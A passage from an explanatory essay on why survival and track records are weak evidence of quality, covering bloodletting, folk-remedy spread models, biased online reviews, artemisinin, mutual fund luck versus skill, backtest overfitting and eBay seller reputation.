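A single doctor would have had great trouble noticing a difference of this size. If the true death rates were 19.9% and 12.8%, he would have needed about 420 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A doctor who bled everyone had no second group for comparison. About four in five of his patients recovered, and each recovery looked like evidence that bleeding worked.

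Bleeding also quickly relieved breathlessness, which a doctor could see at once. *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, an 1836 review of Louis's work, notes this relief and suggests that it is why doctors everywhere had used bleeding for inflamed lungs. Louis described a young man with pneumonia who lost 25 ounces of blood and soon felt much better. Visitors to the ward the next day thought the bleeding had stopped the disease, but the pneumonia had spread further through his lungs, and he did not begin to recover until the ninth or tenth day. The doctors were judging recovery by ease of breathing, which bleeding improved while the disease got worse.

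*Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* (Hartman, 2009) gives more general reasons. Many illnesses end without treatment. People tend to seek help when their symptoms are worse than usual, so they will probably feel better at the next visit whatever the doctor does, an effect called regression to the mean. A confident doctor can also make a patient feel better even if the treatment itself does nothing, and both doctor and patient tend to notice and remember the results they hoped for.

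One nineteenth-century contributor to the *Abstract of the Proceedings of the Buffalo Medical Association* agreed that recoveries are no test of a treatment if the disease tends to heal by itself. He still defended bleeding because, he argued, nobody had shown that the more violent kind of pneumonia tends to do so.

### Why so many cultures bled the sick

Respect for Hippocrates and Galen could explain why bloodletting lasted in Europe, but not why it appeared elsewhere. In 2015, Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier searched a large database of anthropological reports and found bloodletting in many unrelated cultures, which used it for different complaints and in different ways. If it had spread because it cured a particular disease, we would expect these cultures to agree more about when to use it. They concluded that bloodletting appeals to intuitions people share everywhere.

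In an experiment in the United States, where people no longer practise bloodletting, participants passed stories along a chain. Stories about bloodletting survived more retellings than stories about some other common therapies. In another experiment, a story about an accidental cut could turn into one about bloodletting as people retold it.

In these experiments, a story survives if people remember it, whether or not real patients recover. Agreement among many cultures is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Unlike Hacking's two microscopes, two societies can easily share a fault, in this case a mistaken intuition.

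### How a useless remedy can outspread a good one

Sick people also learn remedies by watching each other. In *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009) modeled mathematically how such remedies spread. In their model, sick people who see another sick person use a remedy copy it at a constant rate. They don't judge whether it works, because they would have to know, for example, whether the other person had the same illness and would have recovered anyway. Once someone is using the remedy, the slower he recovers, the more likely he is to give it up.

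In the simplest version, people fall ill once and stop demonstrating the remedy when they recover. A demonstration thus ends with recovery, abandonment or death, and the average number of people that one user converts is

w = α / (μ + ν + η + τ + σ)

All the letters on the right are rates per year. A sick user converts α people per year, σ is the natural rate of recovery, and τ is the amount the remedy adds to that rate. Users abandon the remedy at the rate η, while μ and ν are the death rates from other causes and from the illness. The sum in brackets is the rate at which demonstrations end, so its reciprocal is the average length of a demonstration in years. A remedy spreads if w is above 1 and eventually dies out if w is below 1.

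The abandonment rate depends on the speed of recovery:

η = ρe^(−a(σ + τ))

ρ is the abandonment rate for a remedy that prevents recovery completely, and a measures how strongly users respond to faster recovery. The paper's standard values are α = 12, σ = 6 (an average illness of two months), μ = 0.016, ν = 0.008, ρ = 40.17 and a = 0.5. With these values we can compare a useless remedy with one that doubles the rate of recovery.

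| | Useless remedy | Good remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural recovery rate, σ | 6 | 6 |
| Recovery rate added by the remedy, τ | 0 | 6 |
| Abandonment rate, η | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Death rates, μ + ν | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Total rate at which demonstrations end | 8.02 | 12.12 |
| Average demonstration | 45 days | 30 days |
| Converts per user, w | 1.50 | 0.99 |

In this example, a quarter of those using the useless remedy abandon it before they recover, compared with under 1% of those using the good one. But the good remedy also shortens the illness, so fewer people see it in use. After ten rounds of copying, 100 users of the useless remedy would grow to about 5,600, while 100 users of the good one would shrink to about 90. Even a harmful remedy that halves the recovery rate has a w of 1.00, slightly higher than the good remedy's.

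A patient who tries a remedy and recovers has only weak evidence that it works. About 75% of people who try the useless remedy recover while still using it, compared with 99% of people who try the good one, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the good remedy is only 1.32.

### When the good remedy wins

The result reverses if the illness keeps returning, if people go on demonstrating the remedy after they recover, or if they abandon poor remedies quickly. The table gives the number of converts per user when only one of these conditions changes.

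| Change to the example | Useless remedy | Good remedy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| Recovered people relapse twice a year on average | 2.4 | 15.4 |
| Recovered users convert 1.2 people per year | 1.9 | 11.3 |
| Users abandon remedies ten times as quickly | 0.46 | 0.92 |

When an illness returns, people who trust a remedy use it again, and new people see them use it each time. At the relapse rate in the table, users of the good remedy go through almost 16 episodes on average before they abandon it or die, while users of the useless one go through fewer than two. If people keep recommending a remedy when they are well, a quick recovery no longer reduces the number of people they convert. If users give up quickly, the useless remedy loses most of the extra time in which others could see it used. Neither remedy spreads in that case, but the useless one disappears faster.

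With the standard values, the result reverses if the illness returns even once in about fifteen years, or if each recovered user persuades even one person every sixteen years. The explanation therefore fits best where people need a remedy once and rarely talk about it afterwards, or where they are very reluctant to abandon it.

Tanaka and colleagues mention folk cures for snake bites, including guaco leaves and the skin of a poisonous lizard. They also cite burning the legs of lame horses, which owners have done for millennia and still do in many countries, although trials have shown that it does not work. Lame horses rarely recover, so others can see the treatment in use for a long time. Their model fits hospital bloodletting less well, because doctors chose it and saw the results in many patients.

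Food is very different from medicine in these respects. Hunger returns every day and lasts until people eat, and they soon drop food that doesn't satisfy them. Tanaka and colleagues therefore expect useless traditions to be rarer in food than in medicine. Cassava processing benefits from this quick feedback, except when the poisoning is slow.

The model's most important assumption is that observers copy without judging. If they could tell which remedies worked, they would copy those, and the useless ones would not spread. People can also ask others how a treatment went, and Tanaka and colleagues admit that conversation could sometimes cancel the effect. Whether it does depends on whether the people who talk about a treatment are typical of those who tried it.

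### The patients who say nothing

de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, compared online reviews with clinical data. They collected 1,359 Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book, of which 587 gave both a change in weight and the time it took. At about six months, 93% of the reviewers (64 of 69) reported losing 10 kg or more. In a clinical trial of the same diet, 27% of participants (19 of 71) had lost that much. The average loss at six months was about 25 kg in the reviews and 7 kg in trials.

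If selective reporting explained the whole gap, a dieter who had lost 10 kg would have been about 35 times as likely to post a review as one who had not. Some of the gap may have other causes. People who write about six months on a diet have usually stuck to it, while researchers running a trial also try to weigh those who gave up. Reviewers may have been heavier at the start. Fake reviews are a less likely cause. De Barra and colleagues divided the reviews into ten periods between 1996 and 2012 and found a similar exaggeration in every one.

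They found the same pattern in 552 reviews of four herbal or vitamin products for women trying to become pregnant. No strong evidence shows that these products work in the general population. In the first menstrual cycle, 53% of reviewers reported a pregnancy, compared with 38% of women in a German study who were not taking the products. In the second cycle, the figures were 43% and 30%. The reviewers should have done worse, because many had already been trying for about a year. The German study excluded couples with fertility problems and taught women to identify their most fertile days.

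Three experiments, each with about 100 people, tested whether such reviews affect choices. Participants saw two diet books with three reviews each and said which diet they would begin. One book had reviews typical of Amazon, and the other had reviews that the experimenters had chosen and edited to match realistic results. People strongly preferred the diet with typical Amazon reviews. They still did when the sets of reviews differed only in how positive they were, but a difference only in the weight lost had no effect. The participants were not necessarily trying to lose weight, and dieters might pay more attention to the figures.

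Selective reporting makes even a long list of successes weak evidence. In the earlier example, ten recoveries among ten users would favour the good remedy by a likelihood ratio of about 16. But if only people who recover talk about their treatment, every story is about a recovery whichever remedy they took, so ten such stories have a likelihood ratio of 1.

de Barra and colleagues prove that a better treatment need not have a better reputation, even when the same bias affects reports of all treatments. Suppose that everyone with a good result talks about it, half of those with a middling result do, and nobody with a bad result does. Treatment A gives 50 good and 50 middling results per 100 patients, and treatment B gives 50 good and 50 bad ones. A is clearly better, but people hear 50 good reports and 25 middling ones about A, and only good reports about B. The same reasoning applies when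 patients with bad results die and their doctors forget them. A doctor who judged early bleeding by the patients who recovered, as in the last column of Louis's figures, would make this mistake.

### Two folk treatments that worked

Some traditional treatments did work. Variolation protected people against smallpox by deliberately infecting them, usually with material from a patient's scabs or sores, to cause a milder case. De Barra and colleagues report that Yoruba healers in West Africa carried smallpox scabs for this purpose, and that people in India and China used similar methods in the seventeenth century. Variolation was dangerous, but much less so than ordinary smallpox. In the Boston epidemic of 1721, about 2% of inoculated people died, compared with about 14% of those who caught the disease naturally.

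Variolation gave people unusually clear feedback. Smallpox is easy to recognize, and survivors are normally immune for life. Suppose half the unprotected people in a town catch it during an epidemic. Each inoculated person who escapes is then evidence for full protection over no protection, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and ten such people give a ratio of about 1,000. Deaths from inoculation were also hard to overlook, because the people who died had been healthy beforehand.

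Artemisinin, now a standard malaria drug, comes from a Chinese herb called qinghao. In 1969 Tu Youyou began leading a research group in Project 523, a secret Chinese programme to find new malaria drugs. Her Nobel lecture, *Artemisinin* (Tu, 2015), describes collecting more than 2,000 traditional prescriptions from old books, folk recipes and practitioners, and narrowing them down to 640. The group soon gave up its first candidate, dichroine, because of severe side effects. *The discovery of artemisinin (qinghaosu) and gifts from Chinese medicine* (Tu, 2011) reports that the group tested more than 380 extracts from about 200 herbs on mice with malaria.

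Qinghao also failed at first. In September 1971 the group began extracting it with ether at a lower temperature, and in October one of these extracts was 100% effective in mice. The following year, doctors gave it to 30 malaria patients in Hainan and Beijing, and it worked in every case.

The physician Ge Hong recorded the use of qinghao against malarial fevers in the fourth century. But Tu notes that the old books gave few details about which species or part of the plant to use. The name covers at least six species, and only one contains a useful amount of artemisinin. Later books recommended qinghao soup, pills and powders. If heat destroys the active substance, as the success of the cooler method suggested, the soup may have done little for patients. The herb kept its reputation for some 1,600 years, although many people who took it probably got the wrong plant or a poor preparation.

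### How much a traditional reputation is worth

This screening programme found one major drug among about 200 herbs with some reputation, a yield of 0.5%. That yield can serve as the starting probability that the next herb from such a list will provide a major drug. The estimate is rough, because one success in 200 is compatible with a true yield anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%. People also remember this programme because it succeeded, so the average yield of all such programmes may be lower.

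To find out how much the reputation adds, we would need to know how often similar plants that nobody recommends for malaria yield a drug. If one in 2,000 did, a traditional recommendation would have a likelihood ratio of about 10. Tu's group did not run that comparison. She mentions an American army programme that had screened over 214,000 compounds by 1972 without a breakthrough, although it later produced the malaria drug mefloquine. Tradition looks far better than that programme, but a herb contains many compounds, so testing one herb gives more chances of success than testing one compound.

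The share of remedies that pass also depends on how demanding the test is. Tanaka and colleagues report that Malaysian authorities rejected 37.3% of nearly 25,000 applications to register traditional medicines, judging the products unsafe or ineffective. The other 62.7% passed, but approval for sale is a much easier test than curing malaria in mice.

A yield of 0.5% can justify a search when each test uses a few mice and a success could save millions of lives, but it doesn't justify giving a malaria patient an untested herb in place of a drug that works. A screen can also miss good remedies, so its yield may be lower than the share of traditional remedies that work. If Tu's group had stopped in August 1971, they would have counted qinghao as a failure.

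## Investment funds: track records among many competitors

An investment fund pools money from many people, and a manager invests it for a yearly fee. Actively managed funds try to beat the market by choosing what to buy, while index funds hold the whole market at low cost. People who used folk remedies had to judge them from a few recoveries, but fund investors have exact monthly returns that they can compare with the market average and with thousands of other funds. If a good record can show skill in any field, we might expect it to do so in fund management.

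### The market selection hypothesis

In general, economists have reason to expect survivors to be competent, because competition ruins people who are bad at business. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms with profits survive and firms with losses disappear, whatever their owners were thinking. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon everyone still driving is on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight.

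Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, trace how economists extended it to investors, arguing that traders with wrong beliefs lose their money to traders with better ones. They call this the market selection hypothesis. They also describe a challenge to Friedman by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, who argued that a firm that maximizes the dividends it expects to pay keeps only limited reserves, so a run of bad luck will eventually bankrupt it. More cautious firms can last indefinitely, and in the end "practically all of the surviving firms will not have been maximizing profits".

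*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proved a version of the hypothesis for investors. If markets are complete (traders can bet on every possible event), total output stays within fixed bounds, and all traders are equally patient, then traders with correct beliefs survive and those whose beliefs stay wrong lose their share of the wealth.

For example, suppose two traders bet with each other on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One knows this, and the other thinks the coin is fair. If both have logarithmic utility (a standard assumption about attitudes to risk), the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after heads and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after tails, just as Bayes' rule updates odds. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader is typically about 7.5 times as rich as the other after 100 tosses and about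 24,000 times as rich after 500.

If the accurate trader saves 96% of his wealth between tosses and the mistaken one saves 99%, then after 500 tosses the accurate trader typically has only about 1/200 of the other's wealth. The market selects for a combination of accuracy and patience, so a survivor may have more of one and less of the other.

The result can also fail when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain that optimists can push up an asset's price until accurate traders prefer to spend more now and save less. That choice is sensible for the accurate traders, but it eventually makes them lose their place in the market.

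Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, dropped the limit on output and let traders spend their wealth only at a final date. In their model, a moderate optimist can outlast an accurate trader. The optimist's buying makes protection against bad times cheap, so the accurate trader buys a lot of it and gives up wealth in good times, which are more likely. With risk aversion of 3 and yearly volatility of 15%, an optimist who overestimates growth by less than 9 percentage points a year eventually owns nearly everything.

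They also show that a trader with almost no wealth can halve the price of a share relative to a safe bond by buying nearly everything the economy would produce in a disaster. Other traders would then have so few goods in a disaster that they value safe bonds much more highly. Prices can therefore stay wrong even after a mistaken trader has lost nearly all his money.

These models concern people who trade with their own money. A fund manager trades with clients' money and collects a fee in good years and bad. The fund disappears only if clients withdraw or the company closes it, and clients and companies usually judge a fund by recent returns.

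### Ten thousand coin-tossers

If 10,000 managers had no skill and each had an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 312 of them (10,000/32) would beat it every year for five years, and about ten would do so for ten years. Each of those ten could truthfully advertise a record that a single unskilled manager would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of achieving.

Even if some managers are skilled, a perfect record is weak evidence of skill. If 200 of the 10,000 can beat the market in 60% of years, about 16 of them will have a perfect record after five years, as will about 306 unskilled managers. The likelihood ratio in favour of skill is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, which raises the chance that a manager is skilled from 2% to 5%. Ten perfect years raise it to 11%, but we would expect only about one skilled manager to have such a record. Like the psychic Clara's customer, an investor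 needs to know how many candidates tried.

Alchian made this point about old firms with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if they leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so will still be playing after a thousand years. Alchian concluded that one can't infer whether luck explains a firm's hundred-year survival without knowing how many firms started, and how large, risky and frequent their commitments were.

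Borel's game also produces a Lindy effect out of pure luck. The chance that a pair is still playing after n tosses is about 0.8/√n, which is the Pareto pattern with an exponent of ½. A pair that has played for ten years has about a 5% chance of stopping in the next year, and one that has played for a hundred years has about a 0.5% chance. Old pairs are safer because one player has built up a large lead, even though every toss is fair. A fund with many loyal clients may be safe for a similar reason.

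### The best of many attempts

Investors rarely choose at random among survivors. They tend to look at the best record, and this exaggerates quality even more. If scores are pure noise with a normal distribution, the chance that one exceeds z standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). With N candidates, the best should land near the point where N times this chance equals 1, which gives

expected best score ≈ √(2 ln N) standard deviations

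For 10,000 candidates, this approximation gives 4.3, somewhat above the true average of 3.85. Selection also inflates the highest score among many AI answers.

The problem is especially severe in backtests, which apply a trading strategy to past prices to see what it would have earned. Researchers usually score a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. If a worthless strategy has a true ratio of zero, its yearly ratio measured over five years of data varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The table shows the ratio to expect from the best of several independent worthless strategies.

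| Strategies tried | Average best score, in standard deviations | As a Sharpe ratio over five years | Chance that at least one reaches 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.72 | 98% |

A Sharpe ratio of 1.5 is therefore strong evidence if the researcher tried one strategy and almost none if he tried 10,000. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) corrects for this by comparing the reported ratio with the highest ratio expected from the same number of worthless strategies, rather than with zero. It also allows for returns that are not normally distributed. The correction uses the number of independent attempts, and a thousand small variants of one strategy may amount to only a few dozen.

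The expected best score rises by only 1.3 standard deviations as attempts increase from 100 to 10,000, so even a rough count of attempts is useful. But Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, complain that analysts and academics rarely report this count. They add that a strategy fitted too closely to past data can be expected to lose money in some markets, rather than break even.

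Fund companies can hide attempts too. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) describes how companies often give several new funds starting money and open to the public only those that do well. If a company starts ten unskilled funds whose yearly returns differ from the market's by a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best can be expected to beat the market by about 4.4 points a year over the first three years. Databases then include the early returns of the funds that opened, which biases average returns upward. To reduce this bias, Fama and French counted a fund only after it reached $5 million in assets, and they found evidence that the remaining bias was small.

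### Funds missing from the sample

A simple test for skill is whether last year's winners win again. Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann, Roger Ibbotson and Stephen Ross showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (1992) that leaving out funds that have closed can make luck look like skill in this test. The effect depends on some funds taking more risk than others.

Suppose 1,000 fund managers each toss a coin once a year for two years, and the toss decides whether they beat or trail the market that year. The margin is 2% for the cautious half and 10% for the bold half. Any fund that trails by 10% closes at the end of the year, and the researcher has data only on funds that survived both years.

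| | All funds, with full data | Survivors only |
|---|---|---|
| Winners in year one | 500 | 375 |
| Share of them that won in year two | 50% | 67% |
| Losers in year one that were still open in year two | 250 | 250 |
| Share of them that won in year two | 50% | 50% |

Every bold fund in the survivors' column won in both years, because one loss would have removed it. Among the survivors, the first year's winners beat the market by an average of 3.3% in the second year, while the first year's losers only matched it. But a client who followed the winners after the first year would have gained nothing, because those winners also included bold funds that were about to close.

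Mark Carhart avoided this error in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997) by using a database that included funds that had closed. Winning funds still tended to do better the next year, but differences in fees and in the kinds of shares they held explained nearly all of it. Shares that have risen over the past year tend to keep rising for a while, which is called momentum, and last year's winning funds happened to hold many of them. The main persistence he could not explain was among the worst funds, which continued to do badly. An earlier version of Fama and French's *Luck Versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, from 2009, found that persistence was temporary and largely disappeared after 1992.

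### Actual funds and simulated luck

Active investors as a group cannot beat the market before costs, because they and index investors together own the whole market, and index investors earn the market's return. One active investor can therefore beat the market only if others fall behind it. Fama and French found that actively managed American share funds as a group earned almost exactly the market's return before fees from 1984 to 2006, and about 1% a year less after fees. This overall result doesn't show whether some managers are skilled.

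To find out, they took 3,156 funds and subtracted each fund's average edge over comparable index investments from its monthly returns, so that no fund had a true edge in the adjusted data. They then drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and measured every fund's apparent edge in those months. They did this 10,000 times. Each draw used the same months for all funds, to preserve their tendency to rise and fall together. The table gives each edge divided by its standard error, so that short or erratic records do not dominate.

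| Position among the funds | Simulated luck | Actual funds, after fees | Actual funds, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −1.32 | −2.34 | −1.72 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

Before fees, fund results vary more than luck alone would explain, so some managers are better than others. After fees, even funds at the 90th percentile do worse than in the simulation, where every manager earns back exactly what he costs. Only the top 3% of funds match the simulated ones, and correcting for momentum removes most of that result. Fama and French expect a portfolio of these top funds to do about as well in future as a cheap index fund, because it would include both skilled and lucky managers, and nobody can tell them apart.

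Managers' true edges before fees have an estimated standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, while the average standard error of a fund's measured edge is 3.4%. If both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of a fund's true edge is about 12% of its measured edge. A fund at the 90th percentile beat its benchmark by roughly 3.3% a year after fees, or about 4.6% before them. Its estimated true edge before fees is therefore about 0.6%, less than the average fees of about 1.3%. Longer records reduce the error slowly, and a manager with a true edge of 1.25% would need roughly 270 years of returns for that edge to be two standard errors above zero.

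In *Sorting Luck From Skill*, Swedroe reports a similar estimate by the economist Bradford Cornell, who calculated that luck accounts for about 92% of the variation in yearly performance between funds.

In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Harvey and Liu (2022) criticize Fama and French's simulation method because some simulated histories contain too few months of a fund's returns. The test can then miss real skill, even when some funds have a large edge. They also found that a rival method, which had given more favourable results in 2006, too often detects skill where none exists. Fama and French's test may undercount excellent managers, but a client would still have to pick them out from records dominated by noise.

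### Records up to December 2025

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which licenses the indices that many index funds follow, counts every year how many winning funds keep winning. It includes funds that later closed. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, reports that 334 actively managed funds investing in large American companies were in the top half of their group in 2021. Only 15 of them (4.5%) stayed there in each of the next four years. By chance alone, about 21 (6.25%) would have.

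The funds' results look much better over three years. Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Of those in the top quarter, 29% stayed there, but the figure in the previous year's edition was zero.

Among the 2021 winners, 59% were still in the top half in 2022, but only 7% had kept their place by the end of 2023. If the results had been independent luck, about 29% would have. Skill is unlikely to change that quickly. A better explanation is that similar funds hold similar shares and rise or fall together. Several hundred funds therefore provide far fewer than several hundred independent tests, and three good years can mean little more than that one kind of share did well.

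Over longer periods, past winners can even do worse than other funds. Among funds that invest in small companies, 58% of the top quarter in the five years to 2020 fell to the bottom quarter in the next five, and 3% stayed in the top quarter. The main exception is high-yield bond funds, which lend to riskier companies. Of their top quarter, 47% (18 of 38 funds) stayed there over the second five years, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This was the best result among several categories, so it should be discounted somewhat, like the best of many backtests. Lasting differences in fees or in the riskiness of the bonds could also produce it without skill.

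### What a surviving fund has shown

Ganti and colleagues also report that 23% of the American share funds in the worst-performing quarter over the five years to 2020 closed or merged with another fund in the next five years, compared with 10% of those in the best-performing quarter. So 77% of the worst funds and 90% of the best stayed open, a likelihood ratio of only 1.17 in favour of the best. Past returns are themselves weak evidence of skill, so a fund's survival is even weaker evidence.

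Costs affect a fund's record more clearly than skill does because they recur. A fund that charges 1.5 percentage points a year more than an equally skilled rival will leave its clients about 14% poorer after ten years. Higher fees may help explain why Carhart's worst funds stayed bad, although the recent figures do not show the same pattern. Only 5% of the worst quarter in the five years to 2020 were in the worst quarter again five years later, partly because so many had closed or changed their investment style. Clients can read a fund's fees in its prospectus in a few minutes, so they do not need to infer them from its survival.

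The most serious defence of fund managers is that they can be skilled even if this doesn't appear in their clients' returns. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green suggested in 2004 that clients keep adding money to a skilled manager's fund until it is too large to keep its edge after fees. Fama and French reply that clients should then break even on average, but they lose about 1% a year. *Measuring Managerial Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2012) proposes measuring skill by the dollars a manager adds rather than by percentage returns, so a manager who adds 1% to $10 billion counts as more skilled than one who adds 5% to $10 million. This is a reasonable measure of skill, but a new client receives the percentage return.

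Survival can be better evidence against fraud if the fund has been tested. A manager who invents returns can keep going while new deposits cover withdrawals, so surviving many years without heavy withdrawals is weak evidence of honesty. A crisis in which clients demand much of their money back is a stronger test. If 95% of honest funds and only 20% of fraudulent ones could meet such demands, paying every client would be evidence of honesty with a likelihood ratio of nearly 5. Bernard Madoff reported steady profits for decades, but his fraud collapsed in December 2008, when clients asked for billions of dollars he did not have.

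## Online sellers: ratings as a record of past trades

Luck affects an online seller's record much less than a fund's. The buyer of a used camera usually knows within a couple of weeks whether it has arrived. But the buyer pays first, often to a stranger in another city. Since 1995 the auction site eBay has dealt with this problem by letting people rate each sale as positive, neutral or negative and showing later buyers the totals. Most online marketplaces now do something similar.

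A seller's reputation can protect the next buyer by selection, because sellers who often disappoint buyers get bad ratings, lose customers and leave. It can also protect by deterrence, because a seller who would happily cheat may hold back for fear of losing future sales. Selection works only if sellers differ in some lasting way, such as honesty or care, whereas deterrence can work even if all sellers are equally greedy, as long as they expect to keep trading. When a seller is about to close his shop, he will still send the goods if he is honest, but may not if he was only deterred from cheating.

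### When honesty pays

Suppose a seller makes one sale per period and earns a profit of π on each honest sale. If he cheats once, he gains an extra G but loses all his later business, because every later buyer will know. Let δ be the weight he gives to a dollar of profit one period ahead, compared with a dollar now. It is below 1 because he is impatient, or because he may no longer be trading by then. His future honest profits are worth

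δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δ/(1 − δ) × π

so honesty pays if

G ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × π

For example, a seller buys used cameras for $90 and sells them for $100, so he earns $10 on each honest sale. If he takes a buyer's $100 and never buys the camera, he makes $90 more than he would on an honest sale. With δ = 0.95, his future profits are worth 19 × $10 = $190, so he does better by staying honest. With δ = 0.8, they are worth only $40, so he does better by cheating.

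If competition drove the price down to $90, the seller would have no future profit to lose and would gain by cheating his first customer. With δ = 0.95, he needs a profit of at least $4.74 per sale to stay honest. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a price above cost can protect buyers, because a seller who cheats loses future profit. Carl Shapiro added in 1983 that a good reputation must repay the cost of building it. New sellers accept low prices until they have proved themselves, then recover that cost by charging more. If newcomers could charge the full price at once, a cheat would lose nothing by starting again under another name. Someone who runs an AI agent can easily do the same.

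The condition fails at a seller's last sale, when he has no future profit to lose. One sale earlier, a seller who secretly plans to leave still earns more by waiting. If he cheats now, he gets $100 and must stop selling, but if he makes one honest sale and then cheats, he gets $10 + 0.95 × $100 = $105. The last buyer therefore sees a record with no cheating. If buyers knew which sale was the last, they would refuse it. The sale before would then become the last, and by the same reasoning buyers would refuse every sale back to the first.

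The condition also assumes that buyers learn of a fraud at once. If the seller can advertise 25 cameras that he doesn't own and collect $2,500 before anyone complains, he gives up only $200 of honest profit, counting the current sale. Even a patient seller who had not planned to leave would gain from the fraud.

### The same postcards under two names

Sellers with high scores may also write better descriptions and stock better goods, so their higher prices do not show how much buyers will pay for the score itself. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by having one dealer sell under several names. Co-author John Swanson, an established seller of vintage postcards with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating, prepared 200 pairs of similar lots. He used a random device to choose which lot in each pair to list under his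 usual name and which under one of seven new names. He gave all the buyers the same service.

Swanson sold 63% of the lots listed under his usual name and 56% of those under the new names. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more when he used his usual name, or $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%. Some of the premium may have come from former customers, who knew his service at first hand. They made up 24% of the bidders under his usual name and 11% under the new ones, counting each bidder once per lot.

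A seller who cheats and returns under a new name loses only this premium, not all his future profit. At $1.23 a lot, he would have to sell 13 lots as a newcomer before the lost premium exceeded one payment of $14.99. Building a new reputation probably takes more than 13 sales, since the new names collected up to 17 positive ratings during the experiment without a measurable rise in what buyers would pay. The premium could therefore deter a seller from stealing one payment, but probably not from stealing dozens at once.

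In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new names and left them one or two negative ratings. These sellers then sold 14 of 35 lots, while similar sellers with clean records sold 16 of 35, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Buyers had reason to worry more about the negative ratings. In eBay data from 1999, among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71% of sales led to a complaint when the seller had no earlier complaints, compared with 2.5% when the seller had one. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the score on the listing, which was positive ratings minus negative ones, and did not open the details.

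### Baseball cards sent to a grader

Swanson gave good service under every name, so his experiment could not test whether sellers with better ratings supply better goods. In *Price, Quality and Reputation*, Jin and Kato (2005) tested this with baseball cards, whose value depends heavily on their condition. Specialist firms grade the condition from 1 to 10, and a card graded 7 is worth about half as much as one graded 8. The flaws are often hard to see with the naked eye and even harder to see in a photograph.

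In 2001 Jin and Kato followed eBay auctions of five well-known cards for seven months. Many sellers of ungraded cards described them as a 9 or a 10, which nobody could check online. Buyers paid 33% more for a claimed 9 and 51% more for a claimed 10 than for a card with a lower claim. Jin and Kato then paid for 107 ungraded cards, about half from the sellers who made the boldest claims and half from more modest sellers, and had them graded.

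The genuine cards from the two groups were almost equally good, with average grades of 7.30 for the bold sellers and 7.37 for the modest ones. Eleven cards were counterfeit or never arrived, nine of them from the bold sellers.

Sellers with higher ratings were less likely to send a counterfeit or fail to deliver. But among the genuine cards, Jin and Kato found no relation between a seller's rating and a card's grade. They think this explains why better-rated sellers in the auctions they followed were more likely to find a buyer but did not get higher prices. The ratings did not reflect a card's condition because buyers mostly rated whether a sale had gone through promptly, and many could not have told a 7 from an 8 even after delivery. A buyer could rely on the rating to judge the risk of fraud but needed a grader, who charged between $6 and $20, to judge the card's condition.

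### Sellers who are about to leave

One of the sellers who took Jin and Kato's money and sent nothing had first completed seven auctions and collected good ratings. He then waited more than three weeks, until buyers could no longer look up what he had sold. After that he ran 27 auctions in a single week, 25 of which ended in fraud, and abandoned the account. Another seller built up a score of 128 before a run of 31 negative ratings. eBay counted every rating equally, including those people earned as buyers, so anyone could earn a good score by making cheap purchases and use it to sell something expensive. The attacker behind the xz backdoor, a hidden flaw in widely used open-source software, likewise spent years earning trust before exploiting it.

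Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, studied the histories of eBay sellers. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first, but did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

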